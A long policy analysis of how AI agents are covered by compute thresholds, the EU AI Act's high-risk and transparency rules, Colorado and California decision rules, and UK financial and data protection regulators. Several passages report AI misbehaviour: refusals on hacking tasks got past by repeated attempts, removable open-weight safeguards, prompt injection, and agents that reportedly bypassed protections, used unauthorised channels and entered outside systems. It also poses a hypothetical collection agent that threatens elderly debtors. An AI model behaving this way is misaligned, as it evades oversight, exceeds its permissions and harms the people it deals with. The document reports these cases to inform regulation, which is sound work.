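A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider under EU law only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, a limit set by the Commission. If the firm cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a general-purpose model without systemic risk. A firm that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification.

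*Kimi K2* (2025), for example, reports that Moonshot's K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of business records, a large collection, uses 1/15,500 of the original compute. The firm would need more than five trillion tokens to cross the one-third threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower limit of 15% and explain how they reached it. Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, where lower is better. Repeated training runs vary by about 1%, so an improvement of 2% is roughly the smallest that cannot be put down to chance. In the scaling relationship they use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, which gives:

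0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A detectable general improvement therefore takes about 14.4% more compute. The Commission's limit is more than twice that, so a firm could measurably improve a model without becoming its provider.

Either figure would exempt nearly all fine-tuning, which typically takes under 1% of the original compute. The exemption makes practical sense because no regulator could examine every modified model. By the end of 2024, the model library Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. For this reason, Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the calculation altogether. But small amounts of training sometimes have large effects. Pistillo and Villalobos cite work in which additional training worth 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved results on particular tasks, and agent builders usually want that kind of narrow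 improvement.

### Building on a covered model through an interface

Many agent builders do no training. They rent access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's output. Because they use no training compute of their own, they fall below every compute threshold, whatever their revenue.

Caputo traces the difficulty in Europe to the AI Act's frontier provisions, which refer to models. That made sense when lawmakers wrote them but has become a weakness as systems and agents become important sources of risk. California came closer to covering agents in SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model combined with other software, which describes an agent fairly well. SB 53, the law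 California adopted instead, has no such category.

Builders of this kind leave one safeguard in place, because the model stays on its developer's servers and the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The developer loses this control once anyone can download the model.

### Open-weight models

AISI notes that once a model's parameters are public, monitoring and user bans stop working as general safeguards, and users can often reverse training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. Whether the frontier laws apply to a model still depends on compute, even when its parameters are public, and the leading open models tend to use less compute than their closed competitors.

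The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the strongest open-weight models released between July 2025 and April 2026.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% |
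| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 48% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% |

All six are below the EU threshold of 10^25, and so below a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26. V4-Pro's position is uncertain because it is only 3% below the EU threshold, and the likely error in the estimate is larger than that. Synthetic data or reinforcement learning that the estimate leaves out could also push it over.

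Mixture-of-experts designs help explain the low figures. K2 has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If all the parameters had been active, it would have taken about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the American threshold.

Kimi K3 probably falls within the EU's systemic-risk category but almost certainly outside the American laws. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives it 104.2 billion active parameters, so it would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than K2 received, and the American threshold after ten times as many. Epoch's May 2026 data have no compute estimate for GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6 and predate GLM-5.2, so whether those models cross either threshold is unknown.

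Several groups have measured how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

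Other measures of how far open models lag behind closed ones mostly fall between three and eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on a different index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a furniture assembly test on which the lag was about seven months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months from external data. The true lag may be near the top of this range or above it, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

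For cyberattacks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company.

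Kimi K3 arrived soon afterwards. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly and found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it nonetheless completed such an attack, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long cyber tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and K3 had solved some by the summer.

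Models behind the frontier are often good enough for everyday agent work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. This is the opinion of industry analysts, not a controlled test result, but it fits the benchmark evidence.

### Compute as a first filter

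Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this but reply that the most dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a threshold directs attention to the right models at the right time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that regulators require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above a certain level of compute, then restrict only those whose results justify it. Without the threshold, every new model would need expensive testing, which start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

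Heim and Koessler likewise present compute as an initial filter, partly because models that use more compute cost more to develop, so a compute threshold spares small developers. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and argue that most AI rules should not depend on it. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues take the same view and add that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

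The record broadly supports them. The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have always been closed. Two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, both in April 2026. But the relationship between compute and capability is not exact among the top models. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for both models, Grok 4 took several times more compute than GPT-5, yet it scored slightly lower.

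This defence fits EU law better than the American state laws, because only the Commission can add a model that the filter misses.

The threshold is also hard to keep up to date, because more efficient training is a reason to lower it while growth in the number of large models is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold could therefore cover many models that no longer pose unusual risks while missing smaller ones that are as capable as earlier frontier models.

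### How long the filter protects

When a new hacking ability first appears in a covered model, the developer's tests can reveal it, and governments and software companies can prepare before a model outside the law can do the same thing. That head start lasts four to seven months if the recent cyber lag holds. At that pace, open models would match the jumps of April 2026 between August and November. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and K3's results in July suggest that a large advance may take longer to copy.

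A few months is enough time to fix known software flaws but very little time to make law. California's definitions are up for review only once a year, so an open model could match a covered one before the next review begins. The EU is better placed if open developers keep increasing their compute, as Moonshot appears to have done with K3, because their models will then cross its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even then, duties that begin after a developer has published a model's parameters come too late to recall the copies.

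The filter gives no advance warning of ordinary mistakes by office agents, because models below both thresholds can already handle invoices, send messages and change code. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to deal with at least some of the risks from low-compute models, so their defence of the threshold depends partly on how well that regulation works.

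## Rules that depend on what an agent is used for

Some laws apply to an AI system based on what it is used for, regardless of the model it runs on. In the EU, an agent that ranks job applicants has the same legal status whether it runs on a small downloaded model or the most capable one. Such laws could therefore cover many agents that frontier laws miss. But they rely on lists of sensitive uses, and it is often hard to say what a general-purpose agent is for.

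### The EU's high-risk category

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It permits high-risk uses, but most of its duties apply to them. Article 6 defines two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

Article 6(1) covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the law requires an independent body to assess the product. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a component can count as a safety component simply because its failure would endanger people or property. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently can meet this test because a fault could cause a fire, even if the manufacturer sells it as a way to save fuel. Most smart-home appliances do not meet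 it, because a fault would only make the house uncomfortable or raise the bills.

Agents in offices and shops are more likely to enter the category through Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III and its eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses within each area, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive, so working in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk.

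The table applies the list to some typical agents, using examples from the Commission's draft and from Nannini and colleagues.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| Scores a consumer's creditworthiness | Yes | Credit scoring of individuals is a listed use |
| Scores a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No | The listed use concerns people, not companies |
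| Looks for money laundering so that an accounting firm can meet its own legal duties | No | The law-enforcement uses cover only public authorities and those acting for them |
| Reads invoices, matches them to orders and pays suppliers | No | Not a listed use |
| Writes, tests and deploys code | Not by itself | Not a listed use |

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database, all before the system goes into use. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system. The deployer must also tell the people affected that it is using AI. None of these duties apply to the provider or deployer of an invoice agent, although that agent may have more power over a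 company's money than a recruitment agent does.

### Intended purpose

Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The system's capabilities are not part of the definition. The provider assesses its own system, and national authorities can check the assessment.

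Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk. The European Commission reasons that the system's purpose stays the same when a person approves each decision, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. An agent that recommends which applicants to interview is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system within a listed use if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. In the Commission's example, software that processes visa files can scan documents, sort them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates, and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels some documents as more useful than others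 or suggests what the officer should do next. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work, can never be exempt.

The draft makes these exceptions hard to use for agents. Suppose one part of a recruitment agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and a third writes invitations to interview. Extracting qualifications looks like a procedural task on its own, but together the three parts decide who gets an interview. The Commission would assess them as a single system, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk duties by splitting up the work. In one paragraph, the Commission appears to deny the exceptions to any component of an agentic system. Elsewhere it limits the denial to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, and leaves room for functions that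 are truly separable. The Commission needs to resolve this in the final text, because almost every agent consists of linked actions.

### Agents with no fixed purpose

Providers sell many agents as assistants that can do whatever a user asks, so a test based on intended purpose could easily miss them. The European Commission tries to prevent this in its draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The whole system then counts as high-risk.

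Suppose, for example, that a small firm builds an office assistant on an open-weight model trained with 10^24 FLOP and advertises it as able to handle any administrative task. The assistant can read and rank CVs, and the firm doesn't exclude this use in its materials. The firm would have the full set of high-risk duties, while the developer of the underlying model, which is well below the systemic-risk threshold, would mainly have to provide documentation.

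The firm can avoid this by excluding high-risk uses, but a line in the terms of service is not enough if its advertising or examples promote them. The Commission wants the limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes. The test still depends mostly on what the provider writes, so a firm could remove every mention of recruitment from its website and sell an agent that ranks CVs as well as it did before.

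For elections, the draft leaves out general-purpose systems that have sufficient safeguards against being used to influence voting, according to EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), an analysis from a network of democracy organisations. Applying the same condition to other areas would make the exclusion more meaningful, because the provider would have to show, for example, that its agent declines to rank applicants. It would also cost more, and a user who downloads an open-weight model can often remove such a safeguard.

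Lawyers disagree about how broad the draft is. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission means to apply the high-risk rules broadly. Mondaq reports that the Commission resisted pressure to do so. Each view fits part of the draft, which is narrow on household products and companies' credit scores but has a paragraph on general-purpose systems that could bring a very large number of agents under the high-risk rules.

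The guidelines are also not final. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In September, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, on the Commission's help site for the Act, still referred to "draft Guidelines", and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

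### When a customer becomes the provider

A business that buys an agent is normally its deployer. Under Article 25(1), it can become the provider, with all the provider's duties, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The change of purpose matters most for agents because it requires no engineering. Data Protection Report gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose tool, or sets up an agent, to sift CVs or manage staff performance. A personnel manager could do this by typing a paragraph of instructions. The company would then be responsible for the product's technical documentation and conformity assessment, even though it did not design the product and has never seen the underlying model's training data.

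This rule is reasonable because the company chose the sensitive use, and the original provider may not know about it. But the rule assigns responsibility to whoever is least able to test the system, and it works only if the company notices that it has become a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could explain what a company in this position must obtain from its supplier.

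### Dates of application

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

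The Omnibus also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these requirements should apply from August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

High-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission gives that date as 2 August 2026, the original start of the Annex III duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this exemption will work for agents, since providers often replace the underlying model or add tools several times a year. Some of these updates will probably count as significant design changes, but providers have an incentive to argue that each one is minor.

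### How far EU law already covers agents

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act already covers agents without naming them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Agents meet every part of this definition. They consider the lack of a separate category deliberate, because a definition tied to one technical design would soon be out of date. An agent's obligations depend on the area it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects.

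The opposing view is based on how few AI systems are subject to substantial duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and the Act places few requirements on such systems. If agents resemble other AI systems in this respect, most of them will meet the Act's definition of an AI system but fall outside its high-risk category.

These positions are compatible. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common kinds of agent, recruitment agents are high-risk by default, while customer-service and accounting agents become high-risk only if they take part in decisions such as whether to lend someone money. For coding, sales and research agents, the Act mainly adds the transparency requirements of Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The large share of coding in Anthropic's tool-call data also suggests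 that much agent activity falls outside the listed uses, though it is weak evidence of how many separate agents are high-risk.

The Commission's paragraph on general-purpose systems could change this balance if it stays in the final guidelines and authorities enforce it. Many all-purpose office agents would then be high-risk until their providers rewrite their materials. If they do, most agents would stay outside the category, and the main effect would be to shift responsibility to any customer who uses one for a listed purpose.

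The duties may also not suit agents that meet the definition. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. The law would effectively ban such agents, but not until December 2027.

### Automated decisions in Colorado and California

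Colorado and California also have rules based on use, but these depend on the decision a system makes or influences, not on the purpose its provider describes. Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205), as passed in 2024, covers systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person. These decisions affect access to, or the cost of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers must also assess the system's impact and give people a way to appeal. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from several of these duties if they do not train the system on their own data.

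In August 2025 Colorado's legislature delayed the start of the Act from February to 30 June 2026, partly to leave time for changes, so the current rules may differ from the 2024 text.

California's privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. These businesses must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the technology works and, in many cases, let them opt out. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which exempts most small ones.

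California's rules also apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a system if a person understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

Suppose an agent ranks 200 applicants for a job and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications carefully before choosing whom to interview. Under EU law the agent is high-risk regardless of the recruiter's review. Under Colorado's 2024 text it is probably covered, because its ranking is a substantial factor in the outcome. In California, coverage depends on whether the recruiter's review counts as real involvement in the decisions about all 200 people, including the 180 whose applications nobody read. California's approach rewards meaningful human review, but a regulator would have to examine the business's internal practices to find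 out whether that review takes place.

### Authorisation for financial agents in the UK

Financial law has long used a similar test. In the UK, a firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for certain activities, whatever technology it uses. On 24 November 2026 the FCA published guidance on how this applies to agents. The Paypers reports that the activities most likely to need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

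Technology companies cannot avoid these rules by describing themselves as technology providers. The FCA named no company, but it published its guidance on the day Meta launched Muse in the UK, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*. Meta says Muse, a personal agent, can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online. Whether any of this needs authorisation depends on details such as whether the agent arranges an insurance policy or only fills in a form for the user.

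When an authorised firm uses an agent, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible, even if another company built the agent. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept a payment it orders. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Those firms may not represent the whole sector.

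The FCA generally has no power over a firm it has not authorised unless the firm carries out a regulated activity. Parliament and ministers set the list of regulated activities through legislation, so the FCA cannot extend it. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information, without a personal recommendation, currently fall outside regulation altogether, and that this boundary may eventually have to move.

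The boundary between information and advice is hard to apply to an agent that remembers a user's income, debts and plans. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* points out that a general-purpose AI service can narrow someone's options or recommend a course of action without entering a traditional financial relationship. It may then influence the customer as much as an authorised adviser while having fewer duties. The potential audience is large, since only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance. The FCA plans to review the boundary within three to six months of that study, as A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes.

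### American guidance on bank models

American bank supervisors, by contrast, have left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on managing the risks of quantitative models, such as those that banks use to set credit scores. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance with the new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly.

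The exclusion leaves an odd gap in coverage. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and an agent to collect each applicant's documents, run the model and recommend a decision. The guidance covers how to test the statistical model, check its results and monitor it over time, but it does not cover the agent, even though an agent that enters the wrong income will make the estimate wrong just as a badly built model would.

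Excluding agents from the guidance does limited practical harm, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Including agents would have given banks a recognised method for testing them but no new legal duty.

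The exclusion does not free banks from managing the risk either. According to *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by Roval AI, which sells AI products, the guidance says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance excludes. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same argument. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers now have to sort out the difficult questions alone. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information about its use of generative and agentic AI. They had not done so by 9 July, when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described the request as planned.

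### Uses that drift

An agent's use can change after it has been classified. For example, a company might buy an agent to schedule interviews, an administrative task. If a manager later asks it to suggest which candidates to see first, the agent is now ranking applicants, and under Article 25 the company may have become the provider of a high-risk system. The software is the same, and the only record of the change may be the request in the manager's chat history.

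In California, a business could come under the rules because its staff start using the same agent differently. If recruiters who once checked every ranking begin accepting rankings without reading them, the technology has substantially replaced their judgement. Such a change is plausible, since experienced users of Claude Code are less likely than new users to approve each step.

An agent's behaviour can also drift while its stated purpose stays the same. For example, an agent with a memory might learn from a recruiter's choices to favour graduates of certain universities. EU law addresses such changes through the concept of a substantial modification, which can require a new assessment. According to Nannini and colleagues, one of the main unsolved problems for agents is how to distinguish a substantial modification from adaptation that the provider anticipated. A provider can plan for some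 adaptation in its original assessment, but only if it can predict what the agent will learn.

The FCA's plan is better suited to changes in how an agent is used than a single classification before sale. The FCA has warned that a product may need no authorisation at launch but need it later, and it intends to keep assessing services as they change. That is feasible when a regulator already supervises a limited number of companies in one industry, but no authority could follow every business in Europe that gives an office agent new instructions.

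### Harm outside the listed areas

Rules based on a list of uses protect only against the harms lawmakers foresaw. An agent can do serious damage without performing any of the uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, for example by deleting a company's customer records, paying a fraudulent supplier or sending confidential files to the wrong person. Consumer, data protection and liability law may still apply afterwards, but the high-risk rules do not require the business to test such an agent beforehand.

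The Commission's draft deliberately excludes general recommender systems that include political content among other material, even though the Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions, as EPD notes. It would be hard to widen the category without including most of the internet. But because the test is whether someone intends to influence an election, it misses systems that do so as a side effect.

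The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without new legislation. But under Article 7, each new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk comparable to that of the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area, such as control over business payments, would require the EU's legislature to amend the Act.

Extending the list would still be an awkward remedy for problems that can affect agents in any area. In prompt injection, for example, an agent reads instructions hidden in a message or web page and follows them as if its user had given them. The same attack could work on an agent that sorts CVs and on one that pays invoices. From December 2027 the Act will require high-risk systems to be secure, so the provider of the CV agent will have to protect it against such attacks. The high-risk rules will not require this of the invoice agent's provider, even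 though an attacker has more to gain from attacking that agent.

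## Rules that depend on what an agent does and who answers for it

Parts of the EU AI Act apply to every AI system, including an invoice agent outside the high-risk category. Consumer, data protection and liability law also govern a company's conduct whatever software it uses. None of these rules has a compute or revenue threshold, but many take effect only after something has gone wrong, when someone must work out which of several companies was responsible.

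### Banned practices and disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. The two bans that matter most for agents cover systems that distort people's decisions, either through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and they bind the company that sells the system as well as the company that uses it.

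The bans cover systems that manipulate people even if nobody intended them to. Suppose a lender's debt-collection agent learns from past results that frightened people pay sooner, and begins to threaten elderly customers with prosecution. The lender could be in breach even though no one told the agent to do this. But an authority would have to link the agent's behaviour to significant harm, so an agent that only presses shoppers to spend a little more would probably fall outside the ban.

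Article 50 requires less but applies to many more agents. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In guidelines published on 12 November, the Commission interprets this duty broadly for agents. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. An invoice agent that emails a supplier to question a bill would therefore have to name the company it works for. A general notice that a website uses AI would not be enough, and neither would calling the agent an "assistant".

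An authority can enforce Article 50 without proving harm, since the missing disclosure is itself the breach. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the duty is narrow. An agent that reads and pays invoices without contacting anyone has nobody to inform. Jones Walker also points out that people who use AI for fraud are the least likely to label it, and that a label does not show whether the content is true.

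### The UK regulators' joint statement

The UK has no general AI statute, so its regulators apply existing laws to agents. Four of them published a joint statement on 30 October 2026: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the FCA; the Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and Ofcom, the communications regulator. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Poultney's *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* (2026) describes the statement similarly.

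The statement creates no new duty or power, and what a regulator has to prove still depends on the law it enforces. Under consumer law, for example, the CMA would examine whether a business misled its customers, regardless of whether an employee or an agent wrote the misleading message. The statement mainly gives companies notice that they cannot defend themselves by blaming the agent.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, was an early test. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators said they expected companies launching such agents to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against the same requirements. On 24 November, the CMA confirmed that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions, and the ICO said Meta had agreed to a monitoring and reporting arrangement, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation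 Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

This kind of supervision can prevent harm, which a lawsuit afterwards cannot. But Meta's arrangement with the ICO is voluntary, and regulators can negotiate only with companies they know about. They are much more likely to notice Meta than a three-person firm selling a bookkeeping agent online.

### Data protection

Most office agents handle names, email addresses or bank details, so data protection law applies to them. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A business that connects an agent to its mailbox is normally the controller for what the agent does there, even if it knows little about how the agent works. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) reminded companies on behalf of the ICO that they must be able to demonstrate that they comply. The ICO can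 therefore act against poor safeguards before anyone has suffered a loss.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. The ICO wants to establish what risk assessments and safeguards the developers and their testing partners had in place at the time. It said the enquiries were ongoing and announced no findings.

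Those enquiries concern some of the largest developers, but on the same day the ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on how data protection law should apply to agents, aimed at everyone who builds or uses them. Its definition of an agent, quoted in National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), covers any system based on a large language model that has tools, memory, an environment to act in and some autonomy. This includes agents that run on small downloaded models as well as those that run on frontier models.

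The ICO already expects companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to match its permissions and approval steps to the risk, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. For example, an invoice agent could have access to supplier records but not the payroll folder, with a named finance manager responsible for it.

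Of the rules now in force, these expectations come closest to general safety duties for ordinary agents. But they exist to protect personal data, and an agent can pay a company twice for the same order without misusing any personal data.

Some of the expectations are also hard to meet. A controller must tell people what it does with their data, but an agent may consult different sources and contact different recipients each time it runs. The ICO doubts that one explanation at the start is enough, but accepts that further notices and approval steps would slow the user down. National Law Review raises the more basic problem of how a controller can ensure lawful use when it has no real control over what the agent collects. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) gives two of the ICO's examples of what could go wrong: an agent might use more personal information than a task needs,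 or disclose sensitive data to an unauthorised third party.

The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027 and is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Until then, companies have the ICO's provisional views and the general text of the law.

### The EU's proposed rules for shopping agents

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed more specific rules for agents that buy things for consumers, in Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament and the Council may change it. Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the text appeared, says the Act is unlikely to be in force before the end of 2028.

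Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts without human intervention. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, notes that the definition of this software is separate from the AI Act's definition of an AI system. It may therefore include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. The Digital Fairness Act would cover traders of any size, and size would affect only the penalty.

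When consumers first used such an agent, they would have to choose how much freedom to give it. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), they could confirm every contract, confirm only certain contracts based on criteria such as a maximum price, or let the agent buy without confirmation. They could change this choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show key information, including the price and the merchant's identity.

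Many people would probably start by requiring an agent to get their confirmation before it acts. Lewis Silkin reports a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. They may become less cautious with experience, as users of Claude Code seem to.

Article 26(4)(b) would override a consumer's instruction to buy without asking again if the agent's provider has a conflict of interest. Suppose a consumer gives an agent that instruction for a kettle costing up to €40. If the shop pays the provider for proposing the sale, the agent would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation before buying. The agent can go ahead without asking if its provider earns its money from subscriptions and has no ties to the shop.

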